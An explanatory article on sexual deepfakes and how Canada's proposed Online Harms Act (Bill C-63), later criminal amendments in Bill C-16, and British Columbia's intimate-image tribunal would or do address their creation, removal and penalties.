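# Sexual deepfakes and AI-generated intimate images under Canada's Online Harms Act (Bill C-63)

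## What Bill C-63 was and why it covered sexual deepfakes

Bill C-63 was a Canadian federal bill that Justice Minister Arif Virani tabled in the House of Commons on 26 February 2024. Most of it was a proposed Online Harms Act, which would have regulated large social media services. The Act would have required these services to block certain sexual images from view in Canada within 24 hours, including sexual deepfakes, which are images or videos made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) that falsely show a real person nude or in sexual activity. Parliament never passed the bill, which died in January 2025.

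### How people make sexual deepfakes, and of whom

The word "deepfake" dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user who went by that name opened a forum for putting the faces of famous women onto the bodies of performers in pornographic videos. Reddit closed the forum three months later, but the face-swapping code was posted on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and other programmers kept improving it. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report for the Amsterdam security company Deeptrace, found that many of the available apps still required some programming and a powerful graphics processor. One commercial service needed 250 photographs of the target and two days of processing time.

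A program called DeepNude, released in June 2019, removed most of that work. Given a photograph of a clothed woman, it produced an image of her with a naked body in about 30 seconds. It did not work on men because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women. They took it offline within days, after a journalist's article brought more visitors than their servers could handle, and said the world was not ready for it. A few weeks later they sold it to an anonymous buyer for $30,000. By then copies were circulating, and Ajder and colleagues found two new websites selling a supposedly better version, with prices starting at a dollar a picture.

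DeepNude's successors are called "nudify" or "undress" apps. They use a model trained on many pictures of bodies to replace the clothed area of a photo with an invented body that suits the pose and the light. A general image generator can produce much the same result from a written description and a photograph of the target's face. The target need never have posed for an intimate picture, because a portrait from a social media profile is enough. Shona Moreau, a law graduate of McGill University, told members of Parliament in June 2024 that one photo was now enough for a lifelike fake, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage's *Harms Caused by Illegal, Sexually Explicit Material online*. Making one also takes little skill now, since websites do the generating, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *What Is Deepfake Porn and Why Is It Thriving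 in the Age of AI?*

By 2026, people were making sexualized deepfakes with Grok, Elon Musk's mainstream chatbot, and sharing them on X. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, opened an investigation into these deepfakes that January, according to Global News' *Canada's privacy czar set to release report on Grok sexual deepfakes* (2026).

Newly made images also go undetected when platforms compare a file's digital fingerprint with a database of known abuse material. Monique St. Germain, general counsel of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a national charity, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage that a new fake has no fingerprint in the database, which makes removal very hard.

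As the tools became easier to use, more kinds of people became targets. On the five largest deepfake pornography sites that Ajder and colleagues analyzed in 2019, every person shown was a woman and 99 per cent worked in entertainment. A quarter were South Korean pop singers. Five years later, the committee's witnesses described schoolchildren making fakes of their classmates, harassers trying to silence female journalists and politicians, and people stealing sex workers' likenesses.

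Money is now a motive as well. Desai (2026), in *AI is being used to make sexualized deepfakes of teens*, reported that Canada's national tipline had warned that offenders use fake sexual images of children to extort payment. Halmarson (2026), in *How young Canadians are being targeted online using AI deepfakes*, reported a similar warning from the child-protection centre the same day.

### How common they are in Canada

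Police statistics are of little help in measuring sexual deepfakes. The Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-63* (Benmoussa, Chénier and colleagues, 2024) gives 2,524 police reports of intimate images distributed online without consent in 2022. The Heritage committee gives 1,168 for 2023, from a Statistics Canada table that covers only selected police services, so the two numbers may not be comparable and the drop does not prove a decline. Neither number separates fakes from real photographs. The criminal offence at the time probably did not cover fakes of adults, so police had little reason to record them. Cybertip.ca, the national tipline, received 436 reports about the non-consensual distribution of intimate images in 2024, according to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which runs it, but that total does not separate fakes from real photographs either.

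The best Canadian figure on deepfakes themselves comes from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Children's Experiences and Perspectives on Sexual Violence on the Internet* (2025). The polling firm Leger surveyed 1,279 Canadians aged 13 to 17 online in April and May 2025 and weighted the answers to match the census. Seventeen per cent said that someone had made a fake nude or sexual image of them, and another 9 per cent did not know. Only teenagers who had already experienced at least one form of sexual victimization online could take part, so the 17 per cent is a share of victims, not of all teenagers. It also includes fakes made with ordinary photo-editing tools rather than AI.

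A broader survey of more than 1,000 Canadians aged 13 to 18, described by its researchers in Western News (2025), found that 28 per cent had experienced some form of technology-facilitated sexual violence, a term that ranges from sexual name-calling to the sharing of nudes. The researchers gave no separate figure for deepfakes. Multiplying the two surveys' percentages suggests that roughly one teenager in twenty has had a fake sexual image made of them, but the surveys used different definitions and age bands, so this is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

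In the Leger survey, 18 per cent of boys and 16 per cent of girls reported fakes, which the centre does not treat as a real difference. This is surprising because everyone in the 2019 count was female. Extortion may explain part of the contrast. According to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, criminal groups posing as attractive young women have mainly targeted boys and young men since 2022. An extortionist who has no real nude of the victim can make a fake one. Fowler's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* describes a survey of 1,314 American teenagers in which nearly one in five had made sexual AI imagery or knew someone who had.

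Canadian discussions of the subject usually cite the claim that over 90 per cent of deepfakes online are non-consensual pornography of women. The Heritage committee repeated it from a November 2023 paper by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, which dates the figure to 2022. The figure probably comes from the Deeptrace count, in which Ajder and colleagues found 14,678 deepfake videos in June and July 2019. Of these, 13,254 were on sites devoted to deepfake pornography and 802 were on mainstream pornography sites, together 96 per cent of the total. New Zealand's Classification Office also cites the Deeptrace count, rounded to about 15,000 videos.

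The counting method accounts for some of that 96 per cent. Deeptrace's researchers counted every video on the dedicated pornography sites, including some that may not have involved AI. On YouTube they counted only videos from channels that specialize in deepfakes, because a keyword search mostly turned up videos about the subject. They largely skipped the dark web and sites outside the English-speaking internet, as Ajder conceded in IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. They also counted only videos, so the total excludes the still pictures that nudify apps produce.

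*What You Need To Know About Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes*, a Canadian infographic from the GBV Learning Network, wrongly places all 14,678 videos on mainstream pornography and video-hosting sites. Nine in ten were on specialist deepfake sites.

Dianne Lalonde, a researcher on violence against women, told the Heritage committee that a 2023 study of 95,000 deepfake videos found that 98 per cent were sexually explicit and 99 per cent of those targeted women. Heidi Tworek of the University of British Columbia cited 550 per cent growth between 2019 and 2023. A 550 per cent increase from Deeptrace's count of 14,678 gives about 95,000, so the growth figure very likely uses that count as its starting point.

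The 2019 count shows only that almost all the deepfake videos a small company could find on the open web were pornographic, and that most of the women in them were famous. It measures a share of deepfakes, so it doesn't show how many Canadians are victims. General video generators have since put huge numbers of synthetic clips of every kind online, so the 2019 percentage may well no longer hold.

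### What the bill contained

Bill C-63 had four main parts. Part 1 would have enacted the Online Harms Act, which contained the rules on sexual deepfakes. Part 2 would have added a standalone hate crime offence to the Criminal Code and raised the maximum sentences for hate propaganda. Part 3 would have made online hate speech a form of discrimination under the Canadian Human Rights Act, so that people could bring complaints about it. Part 4 would have changed the rules under which internet companies report child sexual abuse material to police.

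The text of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-63* (2024) lists seven categories of harmful content in Part 1:

- intimate content communicated without consent, a category that expressly took in deepfakes;
- content that sexually victimizes a child or revictimizes a survivor, chiefly child sexual abuse material;
- content that induces a child to harm themselves, for example by promoting suicide or disordered eating;
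- content used to bully a child;
- content that foments hatred, on grounds such as race or religion;
- content that incites violence;
- content that incites violent extremism or terrorism.

Three new bodies would have run the system. A Digital Safety Commission would have enforced the Act and heard complaints about the two sexual categories of content. A Digital Safety Ombudsperson would have supported users and advocated for the public interest. A Digital Safety Office would have provided staff and administrative support to both.

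Operators of regulated services, the social media services large or risky enough to come under the Act, would have had to reduce users' exposure to all seven kinds of harmful content, including hate speech and incitement to violence. Only two kinds would have had a removal deadline: intimate content communicated without consent, which included sexual deepfakes, and content that sexually victimizes a child or revictimizes a survivor.

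Severity was the government's public justification. "This bill targets the worst of what we see," Virani said on the day of tabling, as quoted in CTV News' *New online harms bill would force major online services…*. But he was describing the whole bill, and his remark does not by itself explain why terrorist content, for example, was exempt from the deadline. An earlier draft provides a better explanation. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Five key elements of Canada's new Online Harms Act*, by researchers at the University of Toronto, reports that the government had first proposed a 24-hour limit for five categories. Critics objected that companies rushing to meet the limit would take down posts that deserved to stay up.

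That objection is strongest where the decision depends on context. It can be hard to judge whether a post foments hatred, and a company facing a fine has a strong incentive to delete it when in doubt. A nude image published without its subject's consent is usually an easier case, and the harm grows the longer it stays up because other users copy and share it. Vivek Krishnamurthy, a law professor who had advised the government on the bill, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage that the removal duty was "very sensible" and broadly compatible with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Removal within a day would also have been faster than many victims get. In the Leger survey, two-thirds of the teenage victims who had reported a nude or sexual image of themselves to a platform waited more than a day for its removal.

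### From the 2021 proposal to prorogation

Bill C-63 drew on two government proposals from the summer of 2021. The first was Bill C-36, which dealt with hate speech and hate crime. The government tabled it on 23 June, and it lapsed on 15 August when Parliament dissolved for an election. Its contents came back almost unchanged as Parts 2 and 3 of Bill C-63. The Online Harms Act developed from the second proposal, a technical paper published in July. According to Benmoussa and colleagues, that proposal would have required platforms to look for and block five kinds of content, including intimate images shared without consent, and to report some illegal material to the police and the intelligence service.

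Pornography sites were already a political issue by then. In 2020 a *New York Times* investigation exposed child sexual abuse material on Pornhub, whose owner had its main offices in Montreal. In 2021 a Commons committee that studied the site recommended giving victims a way to flag images for removal.

Public consultation on the technical paper ran from 29 July to 25 September 2021. Most respondents liked the idea of regulation, but many worried about freedom of expression, privacy, and over-cautious platforms deleting posts by marginalized groups. The proposal to report users to police was especially unpopular. In March 2022 the government appointed twelve experts to rethink the scheme. The experts proposed a general "duty to act responsibly", under which platforms would be judged by how well they assess and reduce risk. Nineteen round tables followed between July and November. Prime Minister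 Justin Trudeau had promised a bill within 100 days of the 2021 election, but it took more than two years.

The version that Virani tabled on 26 February 2024 kept the experts' duty and limited the 24-hour rule to the two sexual categories. It also restored the hate provisions, which influenced the whole debate. The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, called the bill an "attack on freedom of expression" before reading it, according to CTV News. The New Democrats supported it and asked for amendments. In an April 2024 brief, Defend Dignity, an organization that works against sexual exploitation, urged Parliament to move the provisions on child abuse material and intimate images into a separate bill, arguing that these could pass quickly while the hate provisions needed more thought.

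The government reached much the same view in December 2024, when Virani announced that it would split the bill so that the Online Harms Act and the rules on reporting child abuse material could go ahead without the hate provisions. But the prorogation of Parliament on 6 January 2025 ended the session and all government bills that had not passed, including Bill C-63.

As of December 2026, the Criminal Code covers sexual deepfakes because Bill C-16, which received royal assent on 18 June 2026, extended the intimate-image offence to them. The 24-hour removal duty is still a proposal, now in Bill C-34, which the government tabled on 10 June 2026.

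## Which images counted and how platforms would have had to remove them

The 24-hour rule depended on the definition of "intimate content communicated without consent" in section 2 of the proposed Online Harms Act, which covered real recordings and fakes separately. A fake would have counted if it was a visual recording that falsely presented a person, "in a reasonably convincing manner", as being nude, taking part in explicit sexual activity, or showing their sexual organs or anal region. It also had to be reasonable to suspect that the person did not consent to the recording being shared.

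### What made a fake count

The definition covered only visual material, so a sexual audio clip in a cloned voice would not have counted. It named deepfakes as an example but didn't define the word or require the use of AI, so a convincing image made in Photoshop would also have counted. Its list of body parts left out breasts, which the Criminal Code's list includes, so whether a topless fake counted would have depended on whether "nude" can mean partly nude.

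On an ordinary reading, a "reasonably convincing" fake would only have had to pass for a real picture, not survive expert scrutiny. The bill had no rule for fakes captioned as fake. "Reasonably convincing" seems to describe how the picture looks, so a caption probably would not have taken it outside the definition, but an operator could have argued otherwise.

The definition depended on whether the person depicted consented to the image being shared. If a woman let her partner make a fake of her for the two of them and he then posted it without her consent, the definition would still have covered the post. The Act would not have applied to someone who made a fake and kept it on a phone.

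A reviewer usually cannot know whether the person in a flagged picture agreed to its publication. The bill therefore required only reasonable suspicion that the person had not, a standard that David Fraser, a privacy lawyer in Halifax, called dramatically low in *Canada's New "Online Harms" bill* (2024). Canadian courts place reasonable suspicion above a hunch and below belief on reasonable grounds. In Fraser's example, a reviewer who is 85 per cent confident that a picture is consensual still has enough doubt to suspect that it is not. But a higher standard would have left many fakes online while victims tried to prove that they had not consented.

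Fraser also pointed out that the definition referred to "a person" without requiring a real one, so it might have covered AI-generated pictures of people who do not exist. This reading seems strained, because an invented person cannot give or refuse consent. The justice minister described the removal duty partly as protection for identifiable victims in a statement on the bill's compatibility with the Charter, tabled in the House of Commons in May 2024. Still, a reviewer often cannot tell from a picture whether its subject exists.

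For a real recording, it also had to be reasonable to suspect that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when it was made. This condition separates a video filmed secretly in a bedroom from a nude scene that an actor performed for a film crew. It makes no sense for a deepfake, because the victim was never naked in front of the camera, and the source photo may be a graduation portrait that she posted publicly. The condition would have excluded most deepfakes. The bill's text does not apply it to them, although Benmoussa and colleagues do in their short summary of the definition.

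### Four images

The clearest example of an image that would have counted is a nude of an adult, made from her profile picture and posted by a stranger. The image is false but looks real, and nothing suggests that she agreed to its publication.

An obvious cartoon of a naked politician would not have counted, however cruel, because nobody would take it for a real picture. A platform could still have removed it under its own rules.

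A fake of a woman in a bikini would also have fallen outside the definition, because she is not nude, exposes no sexual organs and is not engaged in sexual activity. A see-through bikini is harder to classify. After Grok users made pictures of this kind, MPs later extended similar wording in Bill C-16 to cover "nearly nude" images, paNOW reported. If a bikini fake targeted a child and was meant to humiliate her, it might have counted as content used to bully a child, but that category had no removal deadline.

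A sexual fake of a 15-year-old would have fallen into the other removal category, content that sexually victimizes a child or revictimizes a survivor. That category covered any visual representation of a child, or of "a person depicted as being a child", in explicit sexual activity, regardless of whether the image was convincing or anyone had consented. An image that showed a child's sexual organs but no sexual activity was covered only if it was reasonable to suspect a sexual purpose. A nude fake that met neither test could still have counted as intimate content, which had no age limit.

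For the child category, the Digital Safety Commission could also have made regulations requiring operators to use technology that stops such material from being uploaded. Lianna McDonald of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Justice and Human Rights that her organization had already processed close to 4,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of children (*Evidence Number 125*, 2024).

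### From a flag to a decision

Under section 67, an operator would have had 24 hours to block a fake in Canada and notify the person who posted it if the operator came across it without a user's flag and had reasonable grounds to suspect that it belonged to either removal category. Under section 68, any user could have flagged a fake, not only the person pictured, and the 24 hours would have run from the flag, even if no moderator had looked at it yet.

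Within that time the operator would have had to assess the flag. It could have dismissed the flag only if it was trivial, frivolous, vexatious or made in bad faith, or if someone had already flagged the same content and a further assessment was unnecessary in the circumstances. Doubt about whether the picture met the definition was not a ground for dismissal. If the operator could not dismiss the flag, it would have had to block the picture before examining that question, and notify both the poster and the flagger.

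Both users could then have made arguments about whether the picture belonged to the prohibited category. Under section 69, the operator would have decided whether there were reasonable grounds to believe that it did. If so, the block would have continued; otherwise, the duty to block would have ended.

The required level of confidence therefore rose during the process. An operator acting on its own discovery would have needed reasonable grounds to suspect that a picture met the definition, while a decision to keep it blocked would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that it did. But the definition required only that it be reasonable to suspect a lack of consent. The final decision on consent would therefore have required reasonable grounds to believe that it was reasonable to suspect, a combination that Fraser called "probably unintelligible". The test is awkward but can be applied.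 The higher standard would have mattered in deciding whether the picture showed nudity and looked convincing, but very little in deciding consent.

Either user could have asked the operator to reconsider its decision under section 70, with another round of representations. If the operator had decided to keep the picture blocked, the block would have continued during the review. But if the operator had wrongly restored a fake, the bill did not require it to block the picture again while it reconsidered. The picture could have stayed up until the operator changed its mind, though the victim could also have turned to the regulator.

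Section 141 would have let the federal cabinet lengthen or shorten the default 24-hour period by regulation, and set a different period for each of the two categories. Regulations would also have set the time allowed for representations. The government never made any, so nobody can say how long the whole process would have taken.

### Complaints to the Digital Safety Commission

Bill C-63 would have let anyone in Canada complain to the Digital Safety Commission about a sexual deepfake on a regulated service without first flagging it to the operator. *Bill C-34* (2026) would require complainants to first use their best efforts to get a remedy from the operator.

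Under section 81 of the earlier proposal, the Commission could have dismissed a complaint on the same two grounds as an operator could dismiss a flag. Otherwise it would have had to order the operator to block the picture "without delay" while it considered the case. The proposal set no deadline for the Commission's first assessment, so a complaint could well have taken longer than a flag to the operator.

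The complainant and the poster could then have made representations to the Commission. If it found reasonable grounds to believe that the content was of the prohibited kind, section 82 would have required it to order a permanent block in Canada. Its orders would have been enforceable through the Federal Court and, according to the minister's Charter Statement, open to judicial review.

The Act would not have penalized someone for posting a deepfake, so any punishment would have had to come from other laws. The poster could also have stayed anonymous, and the operator would have had to ask for permission before passing on their contact details.

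Fraser thought the Commission's standard was too low for an order by a public body. In National Magazine's *Canada's digital safety balancing act*, he argued for at least a balance of probabilities, meaning the allegation is more likely true than not. The bill used that standard only for deciding whether an operator had committed a violation.

### An invented case, with the possible penalties

Suppose a former classmate posts a convincing fake nude of Claire, a woman in Saskatoon, on a regulated service at 9:15 p.m. on Monday. Claire finds it the next morning and flags it at 8:10.

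The operator would have had until 8:10 a.m. on Wednesday to assess Claire's flag, block the picture in Canada and notify her and the classmate. If it had used the full period, it would still have complied with the law, even though the picture would have been up for almost 35 hours. The classmate might have argued that it was a joke and that everyone knew it was fake. That would not have helped him, because the definition covered fakes and he had no evidence that Claire had consented.

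Now suppose the operator ignores the flag. Claire complains to the Commission on Thursday, and the Commission orders an interim block at 10 a.m. on Friday. The operator complies on Sunday evening.

Missing the Wednesday deadline would have been a violation, for which section 101 allowed an administrative penalty of up to 6 per cent of gross global revenue or $10 million, whichever was greater. Disobeying Friday's order could instead have been prosecuted as an offence under section 120, with a maximum fine of 8 per cent of revenue or $25 million on indictment, the more serious form of prosecution, and 7 per cent or $20 million on summary conviction.

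| Operator's gross global revenue | Maximum penalty for one violation | Maximum fine on summary conviction | Maximum fine on indictment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $120 million | $140 million | $160 million |
| $100 million | $10 million | $20 million | $25 million |

Six per cent of the smaller company's revenue would be only $6 million, so the $10 million figure applies. The percentage applies instead once revenue passes about $167 million. Fraser put the highest possible fine for Facebook at about $15 billion, based on its 2023 revenue.

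Section 97 would have made each further day a separate violation. Claire's picture was still up on five days after the deadline, counting Wednesday and Sunday, so the theoretical maximum for the larger company would have been $600 million. The Commission would have been very unlikely to impose anything close to that. The bill set no minimum penalty, and the Commission would have had to consider the operator's record, its ability to pay and the seriousness of the violation. It also could not have used both an administrative penalty and a prosecution for the same failure.

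An operator would have escaped liability by proving due diligence, meaning that it had taken proper care to prevent the failure. This defence might have worked for a company whose well-staffed review team lost one flag in a brief outage, but probably not for one that left flags unread every weekend. Even if the operator had been penalized, Claire would have received none of the money, because administrative penalties would have gone to the federal treasury.

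### Where removal would have failed

If Claire's classmate had sent the picture to a group chat, the operator would have had no duty to act. Section 6 excluded private messaging features, meaning those that let a user communicate with a limited number of people the user chose. The minister's Charter Statement noted that sending child pornography by private message was already a crime, but the Criminal Code probably did not cover deepfakes of adults like Claire at the time.

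Emily Laidlaw, a University of Calgary law professor who co-chaired the government's expert group, objected to the exclusion of private messaging and gaming companies. She told National Magazine that these companies should at least have had to assess the risks and file a safety plan.

Whether the Act applied would also have depended on where the classmate posted the picture. It would have automatically covered only social media services above a certain number of users, and cabinet never set that number. Cabinet could also have designated a smaller service that posed a significant risk of harmful content. This power would have been important for sexual deepfakes because nine in ten of the videos in the 2019 Deeptrace count were on specialist pornography sites.

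The bill expressly covered adult sites where users share content, which the Government of Canada's *Proposed Bill to address Online Harms* calls "user-uploaded adult content services". Even designation would not have extended the bill to a site that published only its own fakes.

The bill was also weak against reposted copies. Under section 7, operators had no duty to search their services for harmful content, but Fraser thought that the duty to keep content blocked implied some mechanism against reposting. The two provisions are easier to reconcile if "content" meant the particular post that someone had flagged. On that reading, Claire would have had to flag each new copy unless the operator found it first. Section 67 would then have required the operator to act.

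An adult victim could have found it exhausting to report the same image each time it was re-uploaded. McDonald told the justice committee that abuse images of children are "endlessly uploaded and re-uploaded", and that her centre sends companies between 10,000 and 20,000 removal notices a day, overwhelmingly for material it already knew about. The power to require upload filters applied only to the child category, so it would not have helped an adult victim. A platform can make a digital fingerprint of a fake once someone has flagged it, but the bill did not expressly require that for adults' images.

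A successful block would have applied only in Canada. Claire's relatives in the United States could still have opened the picture, and so could anyone in Canada who used a virtual private network to appear to be elsewhere. The operator could have chosen to delete the picture worldwide but would not have had to.

The removal rules would not have covered a stand-alone nudify app or image generator that returns a picture to the customer who ordered it. The Act defined a social media service as one whose primary purpose is to let users communicate by sharing content, and such a tool does not fit that definition. Search engines were also outside the Act, as Benmoussa and colleagues noted, so a search result could still have led people to a fake on an unregulated site. Bill C-34 would add duties for regulated chatbot services, including a duty to reduce the risk that a chatbot gives users harmful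 content.

### The wider duty to act responsibly

Besides removing images, operators would have had a wider duty under sections 54 to 62 to reduce users' exposure to harmful content. The Commission would have judged an operator's measures by their effectiveness, the size of the service and the operator's technical and financial means, among other factors. Operators would not have had to adopt measures that unreasonably or disproportionately limited users' expression.

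This general duty might have filled some of the gaps in the removal procedure. A large platform could have chosen to match new uploads against fakes it had already blocked, and the Commission could have counted that in its favour. But according to the same committee's *Evidence Number 126* (2024), Anaïs Bussières McNicoll of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association called the duty too vague and warned that operators might monitor everything users post, which the bill did not forbid. She recommended an express ban on mass surveillance.

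Operators would have had to publish rules of conduct, provide tools for blocking other users and flagging content, and name a contact person to hear users' concerns. They would also have had to label certain harmful posts that automated accounts had spread widely, except those in the two categories subject to removal.

Each operator would have had to publish a digital safety plan that included its assessment of the risks, the staff and other resources it devoted to them, the number of flags for each type of harmful content, and its response times. These plans would have given Canada regular figures on how platforms handle non-consensual sexual images, but might not have shown how many were deepfakes, because the bill put fakes and real recordings in the same category and did not require operators to count them separately.

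## What a victim could do under criminal and provincial law

When the government tabled Bill C-63 in February 2024, no offence in the Criminal Code clearly covered a sexual deepfake of an adult. The nearest was section 162.1, which made it a crime to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, punishable by up to five years in prison. Parliament created the offence after two teenagers whose intimate images had been shared online, Rehtaeh Parsons and Amanda Todd, died by suicide. It came into force in March 2015, well before people could make fake nudes on their phones.

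### How the old wording left fakes out

Section 162.1 defined an intimate image as "a visual recording of a person made by any means". The person had to be nude, exposing their genitals, anal region or breasts, or engaged in explicit sexual activity. They also had to have a reasonable expectation of privacy, both during the recording and when the accused shared it.

A deepfake fits this definition badly. The face is the victim's, but the body belongs to a performer or to no real person, so it is doubtful whether the picture is a recording "of" the victim. The privacy condition, which Bill C-63 applied only to real recordings, is also hard to apply to a deepfake.

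In October 2025, Ontario Justice Brian Puddington decided *R v NK*, also known as *R. v. Kapoor*, in which a man had sent pictures of his wife to a stranger on Snapchat. Their daughter found the pictures on his phone, according to The White Hatter, an online-safety educator. One was a real photo of the wife in a bra, and another showed her head on someone else's naked body. According to CP24's *Man accused of sharing fake nude image of wife* (2025), the judge ruled that neither was an intimate image, because the real photo did not show enough nudity and the naked body in the fake was not hers.

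Puddington called the husband's conduct "morally reprehensible and, frankly, obscene", but left it to Parliament to make it a crime. Bill C-63, which was meant to help victims but never became law, expressly mentioned deepfakes, and he took this as a further sign that the existing offence did not cover them.

Five months later, the Provincial Court of Nova Scotia reached the same result in *R v MSK* (2026), a more typical nudify case. A Halifax man had used software, including Undress and Clothoff.io, to make five women he knew from high school look naked in photos he took from social media. He sent the pictures to some of the women and to another person. He pleaded guilty to criminal harassment and to sending an obscene picture, so the only issue at trial was whether the fakes were intimate images.

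Judge Bronwyn Duffy found that the privacy condition was no obstacle. Duffy reasoned that people who publicly post ordinary clothed photos of themselves can still reasonably expect that nobody will turn those photos into nudes. The harder question was whether the fakes were visual recordings.

The prosecution had good arguments that the offence covered deepfakes. Ontario's Court of Appeal had already held that a FaceTime call is a recording, even if nobody can replay it, because the offence should keep up with technology. A government working group had also warned in 2013 that the offence should not require an unaltered image, since that would give the accused an easy defence. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, had similarly argued that on a narrow reading, a man could doctor a nude of his partner, post it and say the body was not hers. Suzie Dunn of Dalhousie University,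 however, thought the plain words covered only authentic images.

Duffy acquitted the man of the intimate-image charge for two main reasons: Parliament was by then debating Bill C-16 to cover deepfakes, which suggested that the existing offence did not cover them, and people are entitled to fair notice of what is criminal. As the prosecution pointed out, Parliament sometimes amends a law only to make it clearer, which weakens the first reason. The second is stronger, since Canadian courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal offence in favour of the accused.

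Neither ruling binds other judges, and the lawyers in Halifax found no binding decision on the point. The guilty pleas show that victims had some protection under other offences. But the Halifax man had sent fakes to some of the women themselves. Harassment would have been harder to prove against someone who quietly posted a fake for strangers, because prosecutors at the time had to show that the victim feared for their safety.

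### Images of children

The law was already much clearer about minors. Section 163.1, on child sexual abuse material, covers a photograph, film, video "or other visual representation", and a representation does not have to record anything real. The Provincial Court of Nova Scotia cited two cases in which judges had applied the section to deepfakes, *R c Larouche* in Quebec (2023) and *R v Legault* in British Columbia (2024). The judge in *Larouche* wrote that people who alter existing abuse images would get no leniency as "mere tinkerers".

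Both offenders had pleaded guilty, so neither judge had to settle a dispute about the definition, though its wording leaves little room for one. Making and possessing this material are also crimes, so someone who makes a sexually explicit fake of a 15-year-old can break the law without showing it to anyone.

### What Bill C-16 changed

In remarks published by openparliament.ca, Justice Minister Sean Fraser used the court decisions to argue for reform, saying that courts rarely point out so clearly that the law needs to change.

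Bill C-16 extended section 162.1 to cover a "visual representation" of an identifiable person, a broader term taken from the child provisions. According to the Government of Canada's summary of the enacted law, the person must appear nude, nearly nude, exposing their sexual organs or engaged in explicit sexual activity. The depiction must also be likely to be mistaken for a real recording.

A committee amendment added the words "nearly nude", which remained in the final law. Rhéal Fortin, a Bloc Québécois MP, objected that the phrase was too imprecise, according to Tech Newsday's *Canada tightens proposed deepfake law to cover ‘nearly nude’ AI images*. Fortin had a point, because courts will have to decide how much clothing takes a picture outside the offence. A see-through bikini like those Grok users generated probably qualifies, but an ordinary swimsuit is less certain.

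The phrase "likely to be mistaken" may cause more trouble. Unlike the "reasonably convincing" test in Bill C-63, it could depend on both where a picture appears and how it looks. Someone who posts a flawless fake on a site devoted to deepfakes could argue that every visitor knows it is fake. A court could answer that the test concerns the image itself, and that people copy such images to places where viewers don't know they are fake.

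The maximum sentence for distributing an intimate image rose from five years to ten. A new offence, section 162.1(1.1), covers threats to distribute such an image, including a deepfake, and also carries up to ten years, according to Justice Canada's *Changes to sentences in Bill C-16*. The new offence matters in sextortion, where the victim may pay to prevent an image from being distributed.

Most of the reforms came into force on 18 July 2026, according to Justice Canada's *Protecting Victims Act*. The reforms do not apply to earlier conduct, so the old definition still applies if, for example, someone shared a fake in 2025 and has not shared it since.

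Making a sexual deepfake of an adult and keeping it private is still not a crime under section 162.1. The offence in the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) applies only to someone who "publishes, distributes, transmits, sells, makes available or advertises" an image, although one MP told the House of Commons in January 2026 that the bill would criminalize creating deepfakes. However, a person who makes a fake and threatens to post it can now face prosecution even if they never do.

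Bill C-16 also strengthened the courts' power to have images deleted. Under the Government of Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026), once a court is satisfied that an image is the subject of a section 162.1 offence, it must order whoever controls the computer system to delete it within 48 hours. The provision does not mention a conviction, so a judge may be able to make the order even if police never identify the poster. But the 48 hours start when the court makes the order, not when the victim complains, so the procedure will often be too slow for an image that is spreading. It also applies only to computer systems within the court's jurisdiction, so it will often be of little use against a server abroad.

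### British Columbia's tribunal

A victim can also use civil law, which varies by province. British Columbia has one of the most developed systems. Its Intimate Images Protection Act came into force in January 2024 and applies to images that someone shared, or threatened to share, on or after 6 March 2023.

The person in the image can apply online, without a lawyer, to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which also handles small claims. As in other civil cases, the applicant must show that their account is more likely true than not. Lee (2026) explained in *Sharing Someone’s Intimate Images in B.C. Now Costs Up to $75,000* that the definition of an intimate image covers people who are nude, nearly nude or engaged in sexual activity, even if the victim's face is not visible.

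It also covers images that someone has "altered in any way", which the province says includes deepfakes and AI-generated content. The wording clearly covers images from a nudify app, which starts with a photo of the victim. It less clearly covers a picture that an image generator makes from scratch, because there is no original recording to alter. A tribunal could read the Act broadly in light of its purpose, but an explicit reference to synthetic images would have avoided the problem.

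The tribunal can order the person who shared an image to destroy it and make every reasonable effort to get it off the internet. It can also order platforms to remove and delete the image. Unlike the regulator proposed in Bill C-63, it can order search engines to stop listing the image. The applicant does not have to warn a platform first, so the platform may learn of the case only when the order arrives, according to Osler's *What cloud platforms, social media sites and other internet intermediaries*.

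In the B.C. tribunal's first intimate image case, in 2024, a man received $5,000, then the maximum, according to CTV News' *B.C. man awarded $5,000 in damages in first-of-its-kind intimate image case*. He could have sought more in the Provincial Court or the Supreme Court, but chose the tribunal's faster and simpler process. The B.C. government's *Intimate Image Claims Regulation* (2026) raised the tribunal's limit to $75,000 in March 2026.

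Larger awards soon followed. Steacy (2026) reported in *Man ordered to pay $20K in damages for sharing woman’s intimate images* that in July a man had to pay $20,000 for repeatedly posting videos he had taken of a near stranger. In August a Kamloops man had to pay a former partner $50,000 after at least twelve of her photos circulated online. By December the tribunal had awarded the full $75,000 in another case, according to The Canadian Press' *Man ordered to pay $75,000 after threatening B.C. woman with intimate images* (2026). The July award concerned real videos and the August one apparently real photos, so they are an uncertain guide to what the tribunal would award for a deepfake.

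### The dispute with X

The most important test of the Act so far concerns an order against X, formerly Twitter. In March 2025 the tribunal ordered internet platforms to remove and delete an intimate image of a woman known publicly as TR. X blocked the image in Canada but left it up everywhere else.

In *Re X Corp* (2025), Civil Resolution Tribunal vice-chair Eric Regehr imposed the maximum penalty of $100,000 on X for not removing the image as ordered. X had argued that British Columbia could not control what people see outside the province. Regehr treated this as a challenge to the Act's constitutionality, which the tribunal has no power to decide, so he presumed the order was valid. X had blocked the image in Canada, but Regehr wrote that this was "really not a solution at all" because most of the world could still see the picture and Canadians could get around the block with a virtual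 private network.

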